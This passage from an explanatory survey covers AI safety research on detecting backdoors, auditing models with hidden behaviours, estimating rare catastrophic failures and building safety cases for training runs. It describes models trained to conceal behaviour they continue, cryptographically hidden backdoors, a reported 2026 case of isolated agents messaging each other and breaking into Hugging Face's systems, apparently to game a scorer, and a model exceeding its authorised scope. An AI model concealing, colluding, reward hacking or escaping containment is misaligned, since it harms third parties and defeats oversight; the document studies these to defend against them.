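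Rarer misbehaviour is easier to catch because a function that matches a normal one almost everywhere except at the trigger must be unusual, and a new function learned from its typical answers won't share that quirk. Suppose ε is one in a million and d is 100. The defender draws about 200,000 random inputs, labels them with the function it received, and learns a new function from those labels alone. The chance that the sample includes any input the attacker changed is at most about 18%. The defender repeats this many times with new samples and takes the majority answer of the learned functions on the suspicious input. If that differs from the original function's answer, the defender reports a backdoor. The chance of a mistake is provably at most about 0.15%.

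This is a vote among many models, much like the consensus method that Christiano dropped in 2018. The general version is impractical because it takes exponential time, but a fast version exists for any class of functions that a fast algorithm can learn.

A defender can sometimes detect a backdoor without learning anything. A decision tree reaches its answer by asking a series of yes-or-no questions about the input. An endpoint reached after only a few questions covers a large share of inputs, so a backdoor that affects very few inputs involves a long series of questions. But in a tree with 1,000 possible endpoints, at most about one random input in 2,000 needs more than 20 questions. The defender can therefore count the questions an input takes and report a backdoor if there are too many. Christiano and colleagues call this a mechanistic defence because it examines how the function reached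 its answer.

Such a defence is harder to design for other functions. Thomas Read found a backdoored logical formula in which every component receives each of its possible input patterns on at least an eighth of random inputs. Checking the components one by one for unusual activity would therefore miss the trigger.

Cryptography limits how well backdoors can be detected in programs in general. Most cryptographers believe that programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that no fast procedure can distinguish two scrambled programs that behave identically. If so, and if some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, an attacker can hide a backdoor in a program of moderate size so that no fast defender detects it noticeably better than by guessing. A defender with unlimited computation could still detect it.

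Ordinary training is unlikely to produce this kind of scrambling, though it could produce networks that are obscure in a looser sense. Developers also have a complete record of how they trained their model, which is information the defender in the game lacks. In the cryptographic construction, anyone with the secret key used to build the backdoored program could easily find the trigger. ARC concludes that methods meant to handle the worst case must track structure as it forms during training, because analysing the finished weights may be too late.

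The theory also fits malign failures imperfectly, because a deceptive model's trigger would arise from the model's design and training data rather than being chosen at random. Christiano and colleagues were therefore dissatisfied with defences that rely on learning a new function. If learning produced the deception once, it may produce it again, and the new models would then share the fault, so a vote among them would not correct it. They thought mechanistic defences were more promising but had few examples.

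### Training against the detector

In 2018, Christiano warned that training away every failure a transparency tool detects may leave only those it can't detect. The concealment training in AuditBench shows that training can reduce the evidence of a behaviour without removing the behaviour. An automated red team found prompts that made the models admit their hidden behaviour, and Sheshadri and colleagues trained the models on those cases. The models then admitted the behaviour far less often but continued it. The researchers deliberately preserved the behaviour by including examples of it in the training, so the experiment can't show how often the same thing would happen to developers trying to remove a fault.

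The training targeted only what the models wrote, not their activations. Even so, on models with the stronger concealment, an auditor with tools for reading or altering activations did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse on average than one that could only converse. The hardest models were those trained on demonstrations with the stronger concealment, and on these no tool of any kind improved on conversation by more than 2.1 points.

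Training can also improve a model's internal representations. Gurnee and colleagues trained a model to state ethical principles if someone interrupted it and asked it to reflect. Its behaviour improved even when nobody interrupted, and the lens began to show words such as "honest" and "integrity". Removing those representations undid most of the improvement, so they were affecting the model's behaviour. The words alone would have been weak evidence, because a model might acquire them in training without acting on them.

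### How much assurance to expect

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that developers might be able to block all jailbreaks systematically if they could see how a model works. At present, they can discover a jailbreak only by encountering it in practice. He argued that seeing how models work could also let people use AI in finance and safety-critical work, where a few mistakes can be very harmful.

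Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, once believed that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards, because a deceptive system's internal computations would be much harder to fake than its answers. *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (Nanda, 2025) explained why he had changed his mind. Networks spread concepts over many units, interpretability tools make errors and miss things, and researchers have no independent record of what a network computes to check their explanations against. He expected no current line of research, including tests of behaviour, to give highly reliable assurance about superintelligent systems. He still thought interpretability was worth funding as one layer of defence.

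The evidence from planted behaviours supports him on reliability, since even the best tool in AuditBench failed in 42% of audits, on models that were probably easier than real cases. It also supports using several methods, because different tools found different behaviours. When the auditor had summaries of automated test conversations, it found a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 attempts, compared with 17 by conversation alone. But the same summaries reduced its success at finding a model's strong concern for animal welfare from 60 attempts by conversation alone to 37, because it relied on them too much and explored less. Adding a layer of defence can therefore weaken the others unless whoever combines the evidence knows how much weight to give each part.

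Nanda's own team has since lowered its aims. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described a move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to methods that researchers can test on current models, using measurable tasks linked to safety. He cited Anthropic's work on Claude's awareness of being tested, in which steering the activations worked better than more complex methods. In an interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, he called himself a convert to probes, which he described as simple and boring but effective.

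## 2024 to 2026: Measuring rare failures in tests and in use

Developers who can't rule out a failure can still estimate how often it will happen. Random testing is a slow way to do this when failures are rare. By the rule of three, showing that a rate is below one in a billion takes about three billion tests without a failure. Researchers have tried to use far fewer tests by concentrating them on dangerous inputs, extrapolating from near misses, or calculating the rate from a model's internals.

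### Learning from weaker versions of an agent

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained agents to drive a simulated car and to keep a simulated human body standing. A typical standing agent fell once in every 110,000 episodes. It had trained for fewer than 300,000 episodes, and even 300,000 random tests would have had about a 7% chance of showing no falls.

Earlier versions of the same agent fell much more often. The researchers used records from training to teach a small network which starting positions were dangerous, then searched for failures of the final agent as follows:

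1. Draw many starting positions at random.
2. Pick the one with the highest predicted chance of failure.
3. Run the agent from there, and start again if it doesn't fail.

They also used the predictor to estimate how often the agent fails. These are the numbers of episodes each task took, with medians over five agents for finding a failure:

| Task | Random tests | With the predictor | Reported saving |
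|---|---|---|---|
| Find a crash | 1,000 | 5 | 198 times |
| Find a fall | 110,000 | 33 | 3,100 times |
| Estimate the crash rate to within a factor of three | 11,000 | 750 | 14 times |
| Estimate the fall rate to within a factor of three | 510,000 | 15,000 | 34 times |

Finding a fall took about 6 minutes instead of 77 hours, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor.

The estimates use importance sampling, which tests dangerous inputs more often than they occur in use and then corrects for the difference. Suppose a system can receive a million equally likely inputs and fails on ten of them, so its failure rate is 10⁻⁵. A predictor picks out 1,000 suspicious inputs, including all ten. If the developer samples tests only from those, each input comes up 1,000 times as often as in use, so each failure is counted as a thousandth of a failure. The developer expects ten failures in 1,000 tests, and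 10 × 0.001/1,000 gives the correct rate of 10⁻⁵. If the 1,000 tests were instead drawn at random from all the inputs, there would be a 99% chance of finding no failures.

If the suspicious inputs include only five of the ten, the estimate will be half the true rate, and the results won't reveal the error. Uesato and colleagues therefore chose starting positions using the square root of the predicted chance of failure, which spreads the tests more widely. The estimate is then right on average as long as the predictor never gives a dangerous position a chance of zero, though with few tests it can still be too low. The savings were much smaller for estimating a rate than for finding one failure because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure.

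The predictor can only learn kinds of failure that earlier versions of the agent showed. It is well suited to predicting falls, because a clumsy agent and a fairly steady one probably fall from similar positions. But versions too weak to recognise tests would give it no examples of a malign failure that depends on recognising a test.

### Rare outputs of language models

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested estimation methods against known probabilities. They used three small transformers and eight kinds of random text, such as strings of hexadecimal characters or scrambled Python code. The rare event was the model ranking one particular token as the most likely to come next. They ran each model on about 4.3 billion texts to find tokens for which the true probability of this event was between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁵. They then allowed each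 method only 65,536 runs, too few for random sampling to be of much use.

Their importance sampling used gradients to find which tokens made the target more likely, and drew those tokens more often. One version chose the token at each position independently. Another changed one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that mattered only together, and it did better on the larger models.

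The alternative was activation extrapolation, which doesn't need any text that triggers the event. The most successful version records the model's final activations on n random texts and splits each activation into two uncorrelated parts. It treats the parts as independent and combines every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial activations, about 4.3 billion in this case. The estimate is the share of these that would produce the target token.

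Suppose the target appears only when both parts take unusual values, each of which occurs once in 10,000 texts. If the parts are independent, a sample of 65,536 texts will contain about 6.5 examples of each unusual value, but almost certainly none with both. Pairing every first part with every second part gives 4.3 billion artificial examples, about 43 of which have both, so the estimated probability is 10⁻⁸. This is correct if the parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts aren't always independent. If the unusual values always occurred together, the true probability would be 10⁻⁴, ten thousand times higher.

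Importance sampling gave the best estimates in these experiments, and activation extrapolation also beat random sampling. Wu and Hilton were nevertheless more interested in developing methods like activation extrapolation, because importance sampling fails whenever an adversary would fail to find an input that causes the rare output. For example, a model might output a cryptographic hash of its input. Nobody can find an input that produces a chosen 256-bit hash, but treating the output as random gives that hash a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶.

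Developers can also train a model to lower its estimated probability of failure. If the estimate comes from importance sampling, this amounts to ordinary adversarial training, because the method relies on inputs that cause the failure. Training on an extrapolated estimate could reduce failures even when nobody has found an input that causes them. To look for a deceptive model, developers could estimate the probability of catastrophe over a range of inputs wide enough to include anything the model might receive in use. They would need to define catastrophe strictly, because even a safe model will do something odd by accident on some inputs in a range that wide.

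These experiments are far from that. Developers could block a single dangerous token, but a real catastrophe would probably involve a long series of actions, and real prompts aren't made of independently chosen tokens.

A follow-up, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026), also found that the estimates were less dependable than the overall scores suggested. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have. Without the adjustment, importance sampling often gave zero for the rarest tokens, because it found no text that triggered them. Extrapolation tended to give estimates that were too high, especially for the rarest tokens.

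Parulekar and Liu proposed reaching the rare event in stages. A probability of 10⁻⁸, for example, is the product of eight steps that each have a probability of 1/10:

1. Draw many activations from a distribution fitted to the model's usual ones.
2. Keep the tenth that come closest to producing the target token.
3. Copy them, and vary the copies at random without letting any fall further from the target.
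4. Repeat until the activations produce the target, then multiply the fractions kept.

This method was less biased than the earlier extrapolation, but it produced some severe underestimates, which the researchers traced to a poor fit between the assumed distribution and the real activations. It generally did better when an estimate ten times too high counted as much as one ten times too low. When underestimates counted much more, the earlier method did better because it tended to overestimate. A developer worried about catastrophes would usually prefer overestimates, but a method that always gives alarmingly high estimates doesn't help them choose between two models.

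Other researchers have moved from estimating the probability of single tokens to that of whole answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) pushes a model's activations towards harmful answers, samples from the altered model, and reweights the results to estimate how often the original model would answer harmfully. The most recent proposal, *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026), samples only from the original model. As the model writes, the method repeatedly shifts its sampling towards the unfinished answers that seem most likely to turn out harmful. Both methods start from supplied prompts, so they can measure how often a known question gets a harmful answer but can't search for questions that do. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as still in its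 infancy.

### Forecasting from the worst queries in a test

Even a test in which a model never fails can help forecast failures in wider use. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so a question it usually refuses may get a harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) called this chance the query's elicitation probability. The researchers measured it for each query in a small test, then used the highest values to forecast the risk of harmful answers across many more queries.

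Suppose the most dangerous of 10 queries typically has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸, the most dangerous of 100 has 10⁻⁴, and the most dangerous of 1,000 has 10⁻². The exponent halves each time the number of queries grows tenfold. If the pattern continues, the most dangerous of 10,000 queries will have an elicitation probability of 10%, and the most dangerous of 100,000 about 32%, although a test of 1,000 queries found none above 1%.

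In general, if p is the highest elicitation probability expected among n queries, the method assumes that

−log(−log p)

rises in a straight line with log n. The assumption comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. Jones and colleagues fitted the line to the ten highest values in each test and extended it.

They also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer across all n queries, which is

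1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one harmful answer across many queries can be high even if each query is very unlikely to produce one. If each of 100,000 queries independently has a 1 in 100,000 chance of a harmful answer, the chance of at least one is about 63%.

In the main experiments, a language model wrote queries asking for dangerous chemical or biological information. Jones and colleagues used tests of 100 to 1,000 of these queries to forecast the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the settings, the average error was 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. Their method, which fitted a curve to the worst ten queries, gave forecasts that were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all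 the queries.

The researchers also used multiple-choice questions to test for power seeking and self-preservation, with 100,000 sets of instructions for an assistant. When no instructions in the small test had made the model favour the bad answer, the forecast of that answer's highest probability was wrong by 14 percentage points on average. A model may also act differently from how it answers such questions.

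This kind of forecasting suits failures that become steadily more likely as queries get more dangerous, but a backdoor may not follow that pattern. If a model has practically no chance of misbehaving until a trigger appears and then always misbehaves, the ten worst queries without the trigger provide no evidence of the backdoor. Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the larger set from the same source, so they didn't test what happens when users change their behaviour, and real attackers adapt to what they have learned about a model. The largest forecasts covered about a thousand times as many queries as the test, while a widely used system may answer billions. Developers can reduce these problems by continuing to measure after release and updating the forecast as real queries come in.

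### Calculating the rate without samples

ARC wants estimates that don't depend on seeing anything close to a failure. Its *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which an output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold. Each holds on one input in a million, and an analysis of the model shows that they are independent, so the probability of catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Measuring each condition separately takes about three million samples in total, while waiting for a catastrophe would take about 10¹⁸.

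ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if it never assumes that untested inputs resemble tested ones. Suppose a program takes 30 yes-or-no inputs and outputs 0 or 1, and a rough analysis of its structure suggests an average output of zero. Someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Ordinary statistics would suggest that the average is close to 1. A mechanistic estimate would rise only to 100/2³⁰, about one in ten million, unless someone explained why the program keeps returning 1. This would be strange for an ordinary program, but it makes sense for a system that may behave well because it knows it is being watched.

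The central conjecture, the matching sampling principle, is roughly that such an estimator, given a suitable explanation of the model's structure, can always be as accurate as sampling for the same amount of computation. The explanation may be as long as the model and just as hard for people to read. ARC would accept doubling the computation used in training to get it. If the principle holds in the worst case, ARC expects the estimators to do much better than sampling on trained networks, which have plenty of structure they can use.

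The calculation is easy for one layer. Suppose a unit adds up independent inputs that each follow a bell curve with mean 0, and the total has a standard deviation of 1. The total then also follows a bell curve, and the average output of a ReLU applied to it is exactly 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating this average from ten thousand samples would give a typical error of 0.006. The next layer's inputs no longer follow bell curves or vary independently, so an exact calculation quickly becomes impractical.

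*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026, with Christiano as a joint senior author) presented algorithms that instead carry an approximate description of the activations through the layers. The description records averages and how pairs of units vary together, and can include further statistics, called cumulants, that describe how the activations depart from bell curves. The researchers proved that, for random networks with a fixed number of layers and n units per layer, their best algorithm reaches a given small error about n times faster than sampling as n grows. In experiments with four hidden layers of 256 units, it was sometimes more than 100 times as efficient as sampling, and its advantage grew as the event became rarer.

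The main limitation is that these networks were random and untrained. Their inputs followed a bell curve, and the proof covers polynomial activation functions, not ReLUs. Training adds the kind of structure that could hide a malign failure. One of ARC's researchers wrote in 2026 that the group did not fully understand a single non-trivial case of finding such structure and using it to improve an estimate. Real inputs are also a problem, since nobody can deduce from a model's weights how often people will ask it for help with homework. The researcher was content to learn that from samples, because nothing has optimised the world to fool the developers, whereas training may have optimised the model to do so.

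ARC has since opened a public contest to improve the algorithms for random networks. Nobody can yet use this approach to estimate how often a deployed language model would cause a catastrophe.

### The price of ordinary reliability

Far more common failures also limit what people can safely give an AI agent to do. METR, a nonprofit that measures how well AI systems work on their own, reports a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), METR put the figure for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more.

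Suppose a model makes fatal errors at a constant rate λ for each hour of task length. It then completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt), so the length it can complete with probability q is −log(q)/λ. Dividing by the 50% horizon gives log(q)/log(0.5), which is 0.32 for a success rate of 80%. For a 50% horizon of exactly 16 hours, the other horizons would be:

| Success rate | Share of the 50% horizon | Length of task |
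|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.32 | 5 hours 9 minutes |
| 90% | 0.15 | 2 hours 26 minutes |
| 99% | 0.0145 | 14 minutes |
| 99.9% | 0.00144 | 83 seconds |
| 99.999% | 0.0000144 | 0.8 seconds |

At high success rates, each extra nine of reliability, such as going from 99% to 99.9%, shortens the tasks an agent can complete by a factor of about ten. Under this model, an agent that succeeds half the time on tasks that take two days of work would succeed 99.9% of the time only on tasks that take less than a minute and a half.

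The real figures may well be worse, because tasks of the same length differ in difficulty. Suppose the model makes 0.02 errors per hour on half of all tasks and 0.2 per hour on the rest. Its 50% horizon is then about 9 hours, but its 80% horizon is only about 2.2 hours, a ratio of 0.24. The harder tasks cause most of the early failures, so they lower the 80% horizon more than the 50% horizon. An agent that notices and fixes its own errors would also violate the assumption of a constant error rate.

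METR considers time horizon measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks. High success rates are hard to measure at any task length, since showing 99% reliability would take about 300 tasks of similar length without a failure. A time horizon shows how much checking an agent's work still needs, but it is not a direct estimate of catastrophic risk, because a failed task is usually benign in Christiano's sense and most cause no disaster.

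### What agents did in 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had exchanged messages, and about 700 had joined the attack. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that OpenAI then tightened controls on network access and permissions and paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run.

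This looks like a malign failure by Christiano's definition, because the agents were competent and used their abilities for something their developers had not intended. METR thought their main motive was to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, which makes the breach closer to reward hacking than to an attempt to seize control. Parts of the breach may have been benign, if some agents wrongly believed that the outside systems were a legitimate part of the exercise. The harm to Hugging Face was the same either way, but clearer instructions could correct that mistaken belief and would do little about an agent that understood the limits and ignored them.

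In September, Reuters reported that OpenAI had shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. This behaviour could be a benign failure, if the model misread its instructions, or a malign one, if it had learned that exceeding its authority gets the task done. A count of violations does not distinguish between the two.

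Neither case gives a useful failure rate. The agents in the Hugging Face breach were communicating, so 700 participants are closer to one failure than to 700 independent ones, and the breach doesn't show that an agent has a 58% chance of joining an attack. In 2017, Christiano had worried about this kind of simultaneous failure. The evaluation also required hacking, which most users don't ask for. Calculating a rate for ordinary use would require a record of all the comparable situations in which agents stayed within their limits.

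The incidents also showed that developers in 2026 had not yet removed the failures that an ordinary test can find. Methods for estimating a probability of 10⁻⁹ will matter most after they do.

### Evidence for continuing a training run

Before continuing a paused run like this one, a developer could be required to present a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. Safety-critical industries have long used them. For a training run, the argument has to cover harm before release, because an agent with access to tools can cause damage while it is still learning.

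Suppose a run will include 100 million episodes in which an agent could affect outside systems, and the developer accepts a risk of one serious breach in a thousand such runs. The breach rate per episode must be below 10⁻¹¹. Showing this by random testing would take about 300 billion tests without a breach, which is 3,000 times the number of episodes in the run.

A developer could instead divide the risk into parts. If 30,000 tests show no attempt to break out, attempts probably occur in fewer than one episode in 10,000. If the containment then stops all 30,000 staged attempts, it probably fails less than once in 10,000 attempts. Multiplying the two rates gives 10⁻⁸, which still allows about one breach in 100 million episodes. Another barrier that failed once in 1,000 attempts would bring the total down to the target.

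The multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent, which is unlikely with a capable agent. The agent would be most inclined to attempt a breach when it had found a weakness, so its attempts would be concentrated where the containment fails. The safety case would therefore need evidence of how the agent behaves when it has a way out, which Christiano's staged mutinies were meant to provide. It would also need evidence that the agent could not tell those tests from real opportunities to escape.

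The agent also keeps changing during training, so a test that finds no failures in one version does not cover the version a million episodes later. The developer would have to repeat the tests throughout and state in advance which results would stop the run. Records from earlier versions could show where to look for failures, as they did for the falling agents. These records would be least informative just after the agent had gained a new ability, when a new kind of failure is most likely to appear.
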